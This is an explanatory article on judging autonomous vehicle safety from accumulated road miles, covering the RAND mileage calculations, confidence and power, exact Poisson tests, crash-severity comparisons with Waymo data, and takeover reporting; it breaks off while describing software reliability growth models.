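# Demonstrating autonomous vehicle safety statistically from accumulated road miles

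## What it means to show safety by driving

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck in which software steers, accelerates and brakes. Companies such as Waymo now run fleets of them as driverless taxis in American cities. One way to argue that such a fleet is safe is to point out that it has driven a great many miles with few crashes, and that human drivers would have crashed more often over the same distance.

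In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano argued that, compared with humans, Waymo has 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls this kind of argument the "miles driven" approach, one of five ways of judging autonomous cars that the industry was then promoting.

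A claim that accumulated road miles show an autonomous vehicle is safe has five parts, most of which go unstated when the claim is made briefly. The first is the event being counted, such as a death, a serious-injury crash or any reported crash. The second is exposure, the amount of driving over which events are counted. The third is an estimate of the event rate, the expected number of events per mile. This estimate is the count divided by the exposure, and people usually quote it per million or per 100 million miles. The fourth is a human benchmark, the event rate of the human drivers used for comparison. The fifth is an inference from miles already driven to future miles, since passengers and regulators care about how safe future driving will be.

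Each part can be defined in different ways. Kusano described serious-injury crashes to the newspaper as those that send people to hospital, while Waymo's safety data page counts only those in which the police report lists someone as incapacitated or killed. Leaving out exposure distorts the comparison more. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Waymo was adding cars at the time, so the increase does not show whether each mile of driving became more or less dangerous.

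### Rare events and short records

Showing safety by driving is difficult because the events people care about most are very rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test-driving could ever establish that autonomous cars are reliable. They started from the record of human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 92 million miles.

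The fatality rate has since risen to 1.38 in 2021 and fallen to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, almost exactly where it stood in 2013, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, counts deaths that occur within 30 days of a crash. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest official rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the second half of the year is deadlier than the first in most years, so the full-year 2025 rate is a better comparison with 2013. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate, 1.12, for the same six months.

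By comparison, Google's fleet at the time of the RAND study was tiny, with 55 vehicles that had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. They had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. The absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety, because even at the human rate one would expect only about 0.014 deaths in 1.3 million miles. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had roughly an 87% chance of no deaths over that distance, and one fifty times as deadly would have had about an even chance.

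The 11 crashes are a little more informative, but hard to interpret. They amount to 8.5 per million miles, more than four times the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. But seven of the 11 were too minor to require a report to the state's motor vehicle department, and the human figure leaves out the many small collisions that nobody reports. An earlier comparison, cited in the RAND report, tried to allow for this. It found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but was inconclusive on injuries and deaths.

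Kalra and Paddock concluded that showing a low death rate would take at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Engineers faced the same problem with civil aviation safety requirements in the 1990s, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025).

### Crashes as coin tosses

Estimating a crash rate from a driving record requires a model of how crashes arise. The usual choice is the constant-rate model, which assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, independently of every other mile.

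Driving can be compared to tossing a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses on average, where each toss is a mile and each head is a crash. The chance of heads is the same on every toss, whatever came before. Someone who tosses the coin a hundred times should expect one head, but about 37% of the time they will see none, which is the same record they would get from a coin that can't land heads. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proves the corresponding result for vehicles. If a car has an accident once in a given number of trials on average, no fixed test procedure limited to that many trials can reliably tell it from a car that never has accidents, however rare the accidents are.

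Statisticians call a series of such tosses a Bernoulli process. If they treat distance as continuous instead of dividing it into miles, they get a Poisson process. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) sorts earlier studies of autonomous vehicles partly by which of the two they use. For events as rare as road deaths, the choice hardly affects the numbers.

The model treats every mile as a toss of the same coin, so miles driven by different cars can be pooled. A hundred cars driving a million miles each are then as informative as one car driving a hundred million, because only the total count and the total distance matter. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) set out the assumptions this requires in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The vehicle must be a finished version that nobody changes during the count, its driving conditions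 must stay the same, and what happens in one mile must have no bearing on any other. They accept the model as a workable approximation in many practical cases, but note that manufacturers typically update their cars during road testing.

### Miles with and without a supervising human

Autonomous miles are either driverless or supervised. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, have no human at the wheel or supervising in the car. On supervised miles, a trained operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when something looks wrong. At the time of the RAND study, developers almost always tested with an operator, so the study's 1.3 million Google miles are mostly evidence about a car and a person working together.

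In supervised driving, the operator catches some of the software's failures before they become crashes. A crash count from those miles therefore leaves out the mistakes the operator corrected, which are among the most important to know about.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how many collisions operators had prevented by taking over. The Waymo team used data from 6.1 million supervised miles in the Phoenix area in 2019, along with 65,000 driverless miles, and examined every takeover. For each one, they reran the car's software version from its position, speed and sensor data at the moment the operator stepped in, to see where the car would have gone in the next few seconds. If that path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked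 or swerved, and checked whether the two would still have collided.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact if the driver had not intervened. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 that actually happened. A count of real contacts alone would therefore have missed well over half of the total of 47, including five of the eight most serious, in which an airbag did or would have gone off. These figures depend on Waymo's own model of human reactions, which gives one fixed response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Even if takeovers had prevented only half as many contacts, the supervised record would make the software look considerably safer than it is.

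*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) separated miles driven with a safety driver from driverless miles in San Francisco. It found that autonomous cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human drivers did. This is useful for judging the risk of testing on public streets, but it is weak evidence about how safely the same software drives alone. At the time, there were only about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from its rival Cruise.

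Driverless miles all come from the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers mean it to drive. In the Phoenix study, the domain was a group of suburbs with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at any time of day or night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 10 p.m. until the company moved the limit to 11, as the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026. A fleet's rate therefore describes only driving inside its domain, while the national figure of 1.09 also covers driving on motorways, in blizzards and at three in the morning.

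### Three claims that sound alike

People who cite a fleet's record often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the fleet had fewer crashes than expected. This claim is about the past, and anyone with the data can check it once the benchmark is settled. For the 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The expected number is the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles multiplied by the miles driven. Waymo (2026), a post from September of that year, describes the same 841 crashes as "prevented". This goes further, because it assumes that without the robotaxis human drivers would have driven those same miles and crashed at the benchmark rate.

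The claim that a fleet's underlying event rate is lower than the human rate is stronger than the claim that the fleet has had fewer events than the human rate predicts. Nobody can observe the underlying rate, only the events that occur, and a low count may be luck. Google's early fleet had no deaths where the human rate predicts 0.014, so it had fewer than expected, but this was almost no evidence about its underlying rate. *Certified Control* (2021) makes the same distinction between the level of safety a system has reached and the confidence anyone is entitled to have in it.

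Classical statistics measures that confidence by how unlikely a bad system would be to produce a good record. Zhao and colleagues explain that if a fleet passes a test for some maximum failure rate at 95% confidence with no failures, a fleet whose true rate was above that maximum would have had at most a 5% chance of driving the same distance without a failure. The 95% is easily mistaken for the probability that the fleet is safe enough, which also depends on what one had reason to believe about the system before it drove.

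People act on the claim that the fleet's crash rate will stay lower than that of human drivers next year. That claim depends on next year's fleet resembling the one that earned the record, which it often does not. Schwall and colleagues warned that their results, published in late 2020, mostly described how the software performed in 2019. The fleet may also move to new cities or start driving in snow. Human drivers change too. Kalra and Paddock call their death rate a moving target because it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that beats the drivers of one period may not beat those of another. Waymo describes its published comparison as "retrospective validation" and says it uses separate methods to judge whether the system is ready.

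Driving more miles cannot establish every premise, because each can fail separately. A fleet may have enough miles but the wrong benchmark, or a fair benchmark but software that has changed since the count began. The premises therefore have to be examined one at a time. The number of miles comes first, because too few miles support no conclusion even if the other premises hold.

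## How many miles the statistics require

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to establish an upper bound on its death rate, to measure that rate, and to show that it is lower than the human one. The distances range from 275 million miles to hundreds of billions. The largest apply to fleets only slightly safer than human drivers, and much safer fleets need far fewer miles.

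### A record with no deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving a mile without one is $R = 1 - F$, which engineers call the reliability. Under the constant-rate model each mile is independent, so the chance of driving all $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$.

The confidence level $C$ is the chance that a fleet with reliability $R$ would have had at least one death over the distance:

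$$C = 1 - R^n$$

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the number of miles:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $F$ is 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1-C)$ is $\ln(0.05)$, or about −2.996, and $\ln(R)$ is almost exactly −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

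The 95% confidence level is a convention, and the required distance depends heavily on it. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% confidence would require 423 million.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer without logarithms. It uses two approximations: $\ln(0.05)$ is close to −3, and for a very small $F$, $\ln(1-F)$ is almost equal to $-F$. The formula then reduces to

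$$n \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Since $1/F$ is the average distance between deaths, a fleet has to drive three times that distance without a death. Human drivers average about 92 million miles between deaths, so the fleet would have to drive roughly 275 million miles. Conversely, after $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is $3/n$.

Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as one in a thousand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

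*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives human drivers a rate of at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Under the rule, showing that an autonomous vehicle matches that rate would take 750 million kilometres (about 466 million miles) without a fatal accident.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives a much lower figure, 30 million miles. It starts from a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour of human driving, and multiplies a million hours by an average speed of 30 miles per hour. The result is lower because this accident rate is about three times the RAND report's rate per mile, and because the distance covers only one average gap between fatal accidents instead of three. A fleet no better than the benchmark would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, so the confidence is only 63%.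 At the same accident rate, 95% confidence would require 90 million miles.

A test that permits no deaths is the shortest possible, but it fails many good fleets. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 9% chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same problem in its handbook's chapter on product reliability, where it calls short tests less "fair" to the supplier because an acceptable product can easily fail through bad luck.

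The remedy is a longer test that allows a few failures. According to a table published by NIST, a test at 95% confidence has to last 3.00 times the average gap between failures if it allows none, 4.74 times if it allows one, and 6.30 times if it allows two. For road deaths at the human rate, those multiples are 275 million, 435 million and 578 million miles.

### Measuring the death rate

A record with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. Measuring the rate requires enough driving for deaths to occur and be counted. If there are $x$ deaths in $n$ miles, the estimated rate is $x/n$, but another $n$ miles would produce a somewhat different count. Under the constant-rate model, a count of around $x$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$ in either direction.

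The usual 95% range extends 1.96 times that far on each side, from $x - 1.96\sqrt{x}$ to $x + 1.96\sqrt{x}$. The multiplier comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. As a fraction of the count, the margin of error is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. If $\delta$ is the margin someone is willing to accept, the number of deaths they need is

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

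For a margin of 20%, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $x$ is 96. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred. All American drivers together cover roughly that distance in a day. Halving the margin quadruples the number of deaths required. A margin of 10% requires 384 deaths and 35 billion miles, and a margin of 5% requires more than 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles.

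Kalra and Paddock conclude that autonomous vehicles become harder to assess accurately as they improve. Estimating a death rate to within 20% always requires 96 deaths, so a fleet with half the human death rate would have to drive twice as far as one that matched it.

### Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers

Most claims about driverless safety do not need a precise rate. They need evidence that the fleet's rate, $\lambda$, is below the human rate, $H$. Kalra and Paddock set this up as a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the fleet is no safer than human drivers, and gives that assumption up only if the upper end of the estimated range falls below $H$:

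$$\frac{x + 1.645\sqrt{x}}{n} < H$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only one side of the range matters. A dangerous fleet could look safe only if the estimate is too low.

How many miles this takes depends on how safe the fleet really is, so whoever plans the test has to guess. Let $A$ be the improvement over human drivers, so that $\lambda = (1-A)H$. Replacing $x$ with the expected number of deaths, $n\lambda$, and solving for $n$ gives

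$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, $\lambda$ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and $H - \lambda$ is 0.218, so the formula gives just under 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 54 deaths. Zhao and colleagues point out that the safer fleet would average about 43. The difference of about 11 deaths is 1.645 times the square root of 43, which is just enough to pass the test.

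But 43 is only an average. In about half of all such tests, the fleet would have more deaths than that through bad luck, and would fail although it really is 20% safer. The test therefore has a power of 50%, where power is the chance of detecting an improvement that exists. In general,

$$\text{Power} = \Phi\left(\frac{H-\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda/n}} - 1.645\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its middle. At 5 billion miles the fraction equals 1.645, so the bracket comes to zero and the power to one half.

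Confidence and power guard against different mistakes. A confidence level of 95% limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers. Power limits the chance of failing one that is safer, which Kalra and Paddock consider a serious error too, since it could delay a technology that saves lives. For a power of 80%, the formula needs another 0.842 standard deviations:

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

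For the same fleet this gives 11.3 billion miles, over which human drivers would average 124 deaths and the fleet 99.

Kalra and Paddock also applied the same formulas to more frequent events, namely reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles). To convert the required miles into years, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. They knew of no fleet that large at the time.

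| Purpose | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence, from a record with no events, that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
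| Show a 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The formulas fix the number of events, so in each row the required miles fall in proportion as the event becomes more common. Reported injuries are about 71 times as frequent as deaths, so each injury figure is about one seventy-first of the death figure.

Kalra and Paddock's estimate of the years required has become more outdated than their estimate of the miles. In their RAND report, they judged that no fleet could demonstrate an acceptable death rate by test-driving, even with a perfect record, because 275 million miles would take their hypothetical fleet over a decade. Waymo had driven nearly that distance, 271 million driverless miles, by June 2026. However, Waymo accumulated those miles while running a taxi service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking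 whether a company could prove its cars safe before the public used them.

### How the answer depends on the size of the improvement

The 11 billion miles apply only to a fleet that is 20% safer. Putting $(1-A)H$ in place of $\lambda$ makes it easier to see what happens for other fleets. At 95% confidence and 80% power, the formula becomes

$$n \approx 567\text{ million} \times \frac{1-A}{A^2}$$

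Because the formula divides by the square of $A$, small improvements take far more miles to detect than large ones. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Even for injuries and crashes, they considered the distances impractical unless the fleet was at least 25% better than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would need 1.1 billion miles, and one that is 80% safer would need 177 million.

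The last of these figures, 177 million miles, cannot be right because it is less than the 275 million miles that a fleet needs even if nobody dies. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average 1.9 deaths over 177 million miles and would have a 14% chance of none, so even a record with no deaths over that distance falls short of 95% confidence.

The formula fails because it approximates the distribution of the number of deaths with a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock recommend that approximation only where the expected count is above 30. A fleet 80% safer than human drivers would be expected to have 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles. By their standard, the formula is sound for improvements of up to about 31%, but they use it to draw conclusions about improvements of up to 90%.

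When deaths are this few, it is better to calculate the chances exactly. Under the constant-rate model, if a fleet expects $m$ deaths over some distance, the chance that it has exactly $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

This is the Poisson distribution.

An exact test starts with a maximum number of deaths. The NIST multipliers then give the distance at which a fleet with human drivers' death rate would stay within that maximum only 5% of the time. The last step is to calculate how often a safer fleet would pass the test over the same distance. The results below are for a fleet that is 80% safer.

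| Deaths permitted | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected for the safer fleet | Chance that the safer fleet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.00 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.74 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 6.30 | 1.26 | 87% |

Readers can check the last row by hand. A fleet with the human rate would have 6.30 deaths on average in 578 million miles. Its chance of two or fewer is $e^{-6.30}(1 + 6.30 + 6.30^2/2)$, or 0.00184 × 27.1, which is 5%. The safer fleet would have 1.26 deaths on average, and its chance of two or fewer is $e^{-1.26}(1 + 1.26 + 1.26^2/2)$, or 0.284 × 3.05, which is 87%.

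A test that permits one death has less than 80% power. The limit stays at one death between 435 and 578 million miles, so driving further within that range only raises the chance of a second death and a failed test. The shortest test with at least 80% power is therefore about 580 million miles, more than three times what the bell-curve formula gives.

Repeating the exact calculation for other improvements, at 95% confidence and with at least 80% power, gives these distances:

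| True improvement over human drivers | Bell-curve formula | Exact test | Deaths permitted in the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | about 220 billion | about 2,300 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | about 13 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The formula underestimates the miles required in every row. It sets the passing threshold from the variation in the safer fleet's death count, but the test is supposed to reject a fleet with the human death rate, whose count varies more. The error is minor for small improvements, but for large ones the miles required are several times what the formula gives.

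"Billions of miles" is therefore a fair summary for fleets up to about twice as safe as human drivers. Fleets that are 80% or 90% safer need hundreds of millions. Any fleet judged only on deaths needs at least 275 million miles at this confidence level, however safe it is.

Nobody knows before a test how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Suppose a company plans a test of 578 million miles because it believes its cars are 80% safer. If they are really 50% safer, they would pass only 39% of the time, and if they are 20% safer, they would pass 12% of the time. Failing the test would not show that the cars were worse than human drivers, because safer cars can also fail if the test is too short or they have bad luck.

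These distances are all for showing that a fleet is better than human drivers. Showing that it meets a stricter target takes more miles, and the number grows as the target gets stricter. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles, half of its human baseline. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 422 million miles without a failure to meet it, which the paper doubles to 844 million as a safety factor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* considers a target a thousand times stricter than the human rate, which raises the required distance from 30 million miles to 30 billion. So if a fleet were a thousand times safer than human drivers, it could show fairly quickly that it was safer, but would need an immense distance to show by how much.

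### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

Kalra and Paddock describe even their largest figures as optimistic. They treated the human death rate as known exactly, and allowing for uncertainty in it would add miles. In the journal version of their study, published in December 2016, they add that developers are likely to improve their vehicles during a test that lasts for years. The early miles would then come from a system that no longer exists, so demonstrating the fleet's safety might require still more miles.

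Kalra and Paddock also mention one way to shorten the test. A regulator might accept driverless cars that are at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, while expecting them to be safer. The right method is then a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Kalra and Paddock give no figures for this, but their formula can be used to calculate them. Suppose the regulator only wants to rule out a death rate more than 10% above the human one. A fleet that is really 20% safer would then need about 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could also pass, but it would need about 57 billion.

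A non-inferiority test requires fewer miles because it supports a weaker claim. A fleet that passes might still be up to 10% more deadly than human drivers, and whether that is acceptable is a political question.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They recommended adding other methods, including simulation, mathematical modelling, accelerated testing and tests of particular driving scenarios. They also suggested pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers would share liability. Even with these methods, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

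For that reason they argued for adaptive regulation, meaning rules that regulators plan from the start to revise. Pilot programmes would produce new evidence, safety boards would review it on a fixed schedule, and regulators would change the requirements accordingly. This recommendation applies whether the required distance is 500 million miles or 11 billion, because in both cases most of the evidence about deaths comes after the cars are carrying passengers.

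### What the calculation takes for granted

The required distances hold only if all of the following premises are true:

- The fleet and the human benchmark count the same kind of event, neither count misses any, and no supervising driver has prevented some of the fleet's events.
- The human event rate is a known, fixed number, and it describes people driving on the same kinds of roads and in the same conditions as the fleet.
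- The software is the same from the first mile of the count to the last, and the same software goes on driving afterwards.
- What happens in one mile has no bearing on any other, including miles driven by other cars in the fleet.
- The miles in the count resemble the miles for which people want assurance. When a member of a system-safety mailing list worked out from the RAND graph that 100 cars could prove a low enough crash rate within a year, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that they would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.
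- The driving record is the only evidence. Bayesian methods, which also use what engineers knew beforehand, can reduce the distance, and in one example from Zhao and colleagues they bring 275 million miles without a death down to 69 million.
- Whoever runs the test chooses the distance and the number of deaths it permits before seeing any results. Suppose a company checks its record at 275 million miles, then at 435 million and again at 578 million, and announces success the first time it passes. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

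## Counting lesser events instead of deaths

Because deaths are rare, the usual alternative is to count more common events, such as serious injuries, airbag deployments, injuries of any kind or reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to the system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be the measure that matters. Autonomous cars will still have the many features, such as seat belts and airbags, that keep crashes from becoming fatal. If he is right, a fleet with fewer crashes will also have fewer deaths, and Kalra and Paddock's 1.6 million miles for crashes can be used in place of their 275 million miles for deaths.

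The required distance shrinks quickly as the event becomes less severe, as the human rates that Waymo uses as benchmarks for driving up to March 2026 show. The distances follow from the rule of three, and the national death rate is included for comparison.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death (whole US, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
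| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opens | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.91 | 770,000 |

The Waymo rates are for city streets, and the injury rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes. This is largely why the injury rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.9 reported crashes of all kinds per million miles.

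Minor events are also harder to count consistently. It is clear whether an airbag opened, but the number of "reported crashes" depends on what companies have to report. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact. The agency then moved the threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a count that spans that date mixes two definitions.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the reports that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and more than one company sometimes reported the same crash. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the incidents. Some had happened on private property or while a person was driving, and others were not crashes, such as a parking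 gate's arm coming down on a car. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police, even counting the doubtful cases. Most of the incidents would therefore never have appeared in a human driver's record.

### From crashes to deaths

Any inference from crashes to deaths relies on this identity:

$$\text{fatal crash rate} = \text{crash rate} \times \text{chance that a crash is fatal}$$

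In RAND's figures there are 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so there are 0.57% as many deaths as crashes, or one death for every 174 crashes. (The chance that a crash is fatal is slightly lower, because some crashes kill more than one person.)

Suppose a driverless fleet crashes half as often per mile as human drivers, or 95 times per 100 million miles. If its crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, it will also have half as many deaths per mile. But if its crashes are twice as deadly, with 1.15 deaths per hundred crashes, it will have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same rate as human drivers. Counting crashes alone would not distinguish the two cases.

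The fleet's own record could show how deadly its crashes are, but this takes as many miles as counting deaths directly. By the rule of three, showing that there are at most 0.57 deaths per 100 crashes takes about 520 crashes without a death, which is 275 million miles of driving at the human crash rate. A fleet that crashes half as often could have crashes twice as deadly without exceeding the human death rate, so it needs only about 260 crashes without a death, but at its lower crash rate these also take 275 million miles. Counting crashes therefore shortens the test only if the deadliness of the fleet's crashes is already known from another source. In practice, people assume it is the same as for human drivers.

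### Whether severity patterns carry over

Bishop's point about seat belts and airbags is a good reason to expect similar results when two similar cars have the same crash. However, seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, and they don't affect which kinds of crash a car gets into. Driverless taxis also travel some of their miles empty, so there are fewer people in the car to be hurt.

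The kind of crash makes a large difference to its severity. Teoh and colleagues judged 83% of head-on crashes and 72% of side-on ones to be possibly worth reporting to the police, compared with 7% of those in which a car was reversing. The share was 14% when the driverless car was standing still and 55% when it was travelling at 45 miles per hour or more. Whether a crash is worth reporting is only a rough measure of severity, but differences this large mean that the average depends heavily on the mix of crashes. If $r_i$ is the rate of crashes of type $i$ and $f_i$ is the chance that such a crash is fatal, then

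$$\text{fatal crash rate} = \sum_i r_i f_i$$

A fleet can change its average severity by changing the mix, even if every type of crash stays as dangerous as before.

Waymo's mix of minor and serious crashes differs from that of human drivers. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Such contacts usually leave dents and scratches. Applying the human ratio of one death per 174 crashes to all of Waymo's reported collisions would therefore predict far too many deaths. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate the equivalent share for human drivers with much certainty, so the 41% figure doesn't measure how much milder Waymo's crashes are than those of human drivers.

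Injury crashes allow a better comparison. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but about half of Waymo's, and in Waymo's the other vehicle is usually the one behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars.

The mix of crash types is less reassuring among the more violent crashes. Over 220.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about 370 crashes in which an airbag opened, 11 of them head-on. Waymo had about 66, eight of them head-on. That is 82% fewer airbag crashes overall but only about a quarter fewer head-on crashes, and with numbers this small, even that reduction could be due to chance. Under the extreme assumption that every death came from a head-on crash, the 82% figure would greatly overstate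 the number of lives saved.

The share of injury crashes that are serious is a more direct test of the premise. Waymo's published rates imply about 157 injury crashes, and three of these, about 2%, involved a serious injury or death. The human benchmarks imply a share of about 6%. They include an allowance for unreported injury crashes, which Waymo does not apply to serious crashes, and without it the human share would be nearly 9%. Because Waymo had only three serious crashes, its true share could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 5% to 6%.

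Waymo's crashes therefore don't seem to follow the severity pattern of human crashes. The difference is probably in Waymo's favour, in which case using the human pattern to predict its deaths from its injury crashes would overestimate them. This may not hold for other companies' cars, or on motorways, which the comparison leaves out. Thomas's point about matching human driving conditions matters even more here, because speed affects both how often cars crash and how badly.

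### Takeovers

A company that still has test drivers in its cars may have few crashes to count, but it has plenty of disengagements, the industry's term for a driver taking over from the system. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report disengagements every year. Some happen because the system detects a fault or a danger and hands over control, and others because the driver decides to step in when the system has detected no problem.

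Takeovers are a poor measure of danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes step in because they doubt the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. And nobody records a dangerous moment that both the car and the driver miss if it ends harmlessly. Many takeovers are near misses, and engineers can learn a lot from them. But almost all the takeovers in Waymo's Phoenix simulations would have ended harmlessly anyway, so the number of takeovers mostly reflects how cautious the drivers were.

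For the same reason, takeover rates are not comparable between companies. Two companies with identical software would report different rates if one told its drivers to step in earlier or tested on busier streets. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the takeover rate as a safety measure encourages companies to improve the rate instead of the car's safety.

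Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) analysed 51 months of Waymo's reports, which covered 528 takeovers. They used software reliability growth models, which engineers developed to forecast failures in software still being repaired. As developers try to fix the fault revealed by each failure, the gaps between failures tend to grow, and the models extrapolate that growth.

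They differ in how they expect the improvement to continue. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes a limited supply of faults. If $a$ is the total number of failures expected in the long run and $b$ measures how quickly they appear, the expected number after $t$ miles is

$$a(1 - e^{-bt})$$

The failure rate then falls exponentially towards zero. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the rate after $t$ miles is

$$\frac{\lambda_0}{1 + \lambda_0\theta t}$$

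where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate and $\theta$ measures how quickly it declines. This rate eventually falls much more slowly, and the failures never run out. The first model is naturally more optimistic about the distant future.

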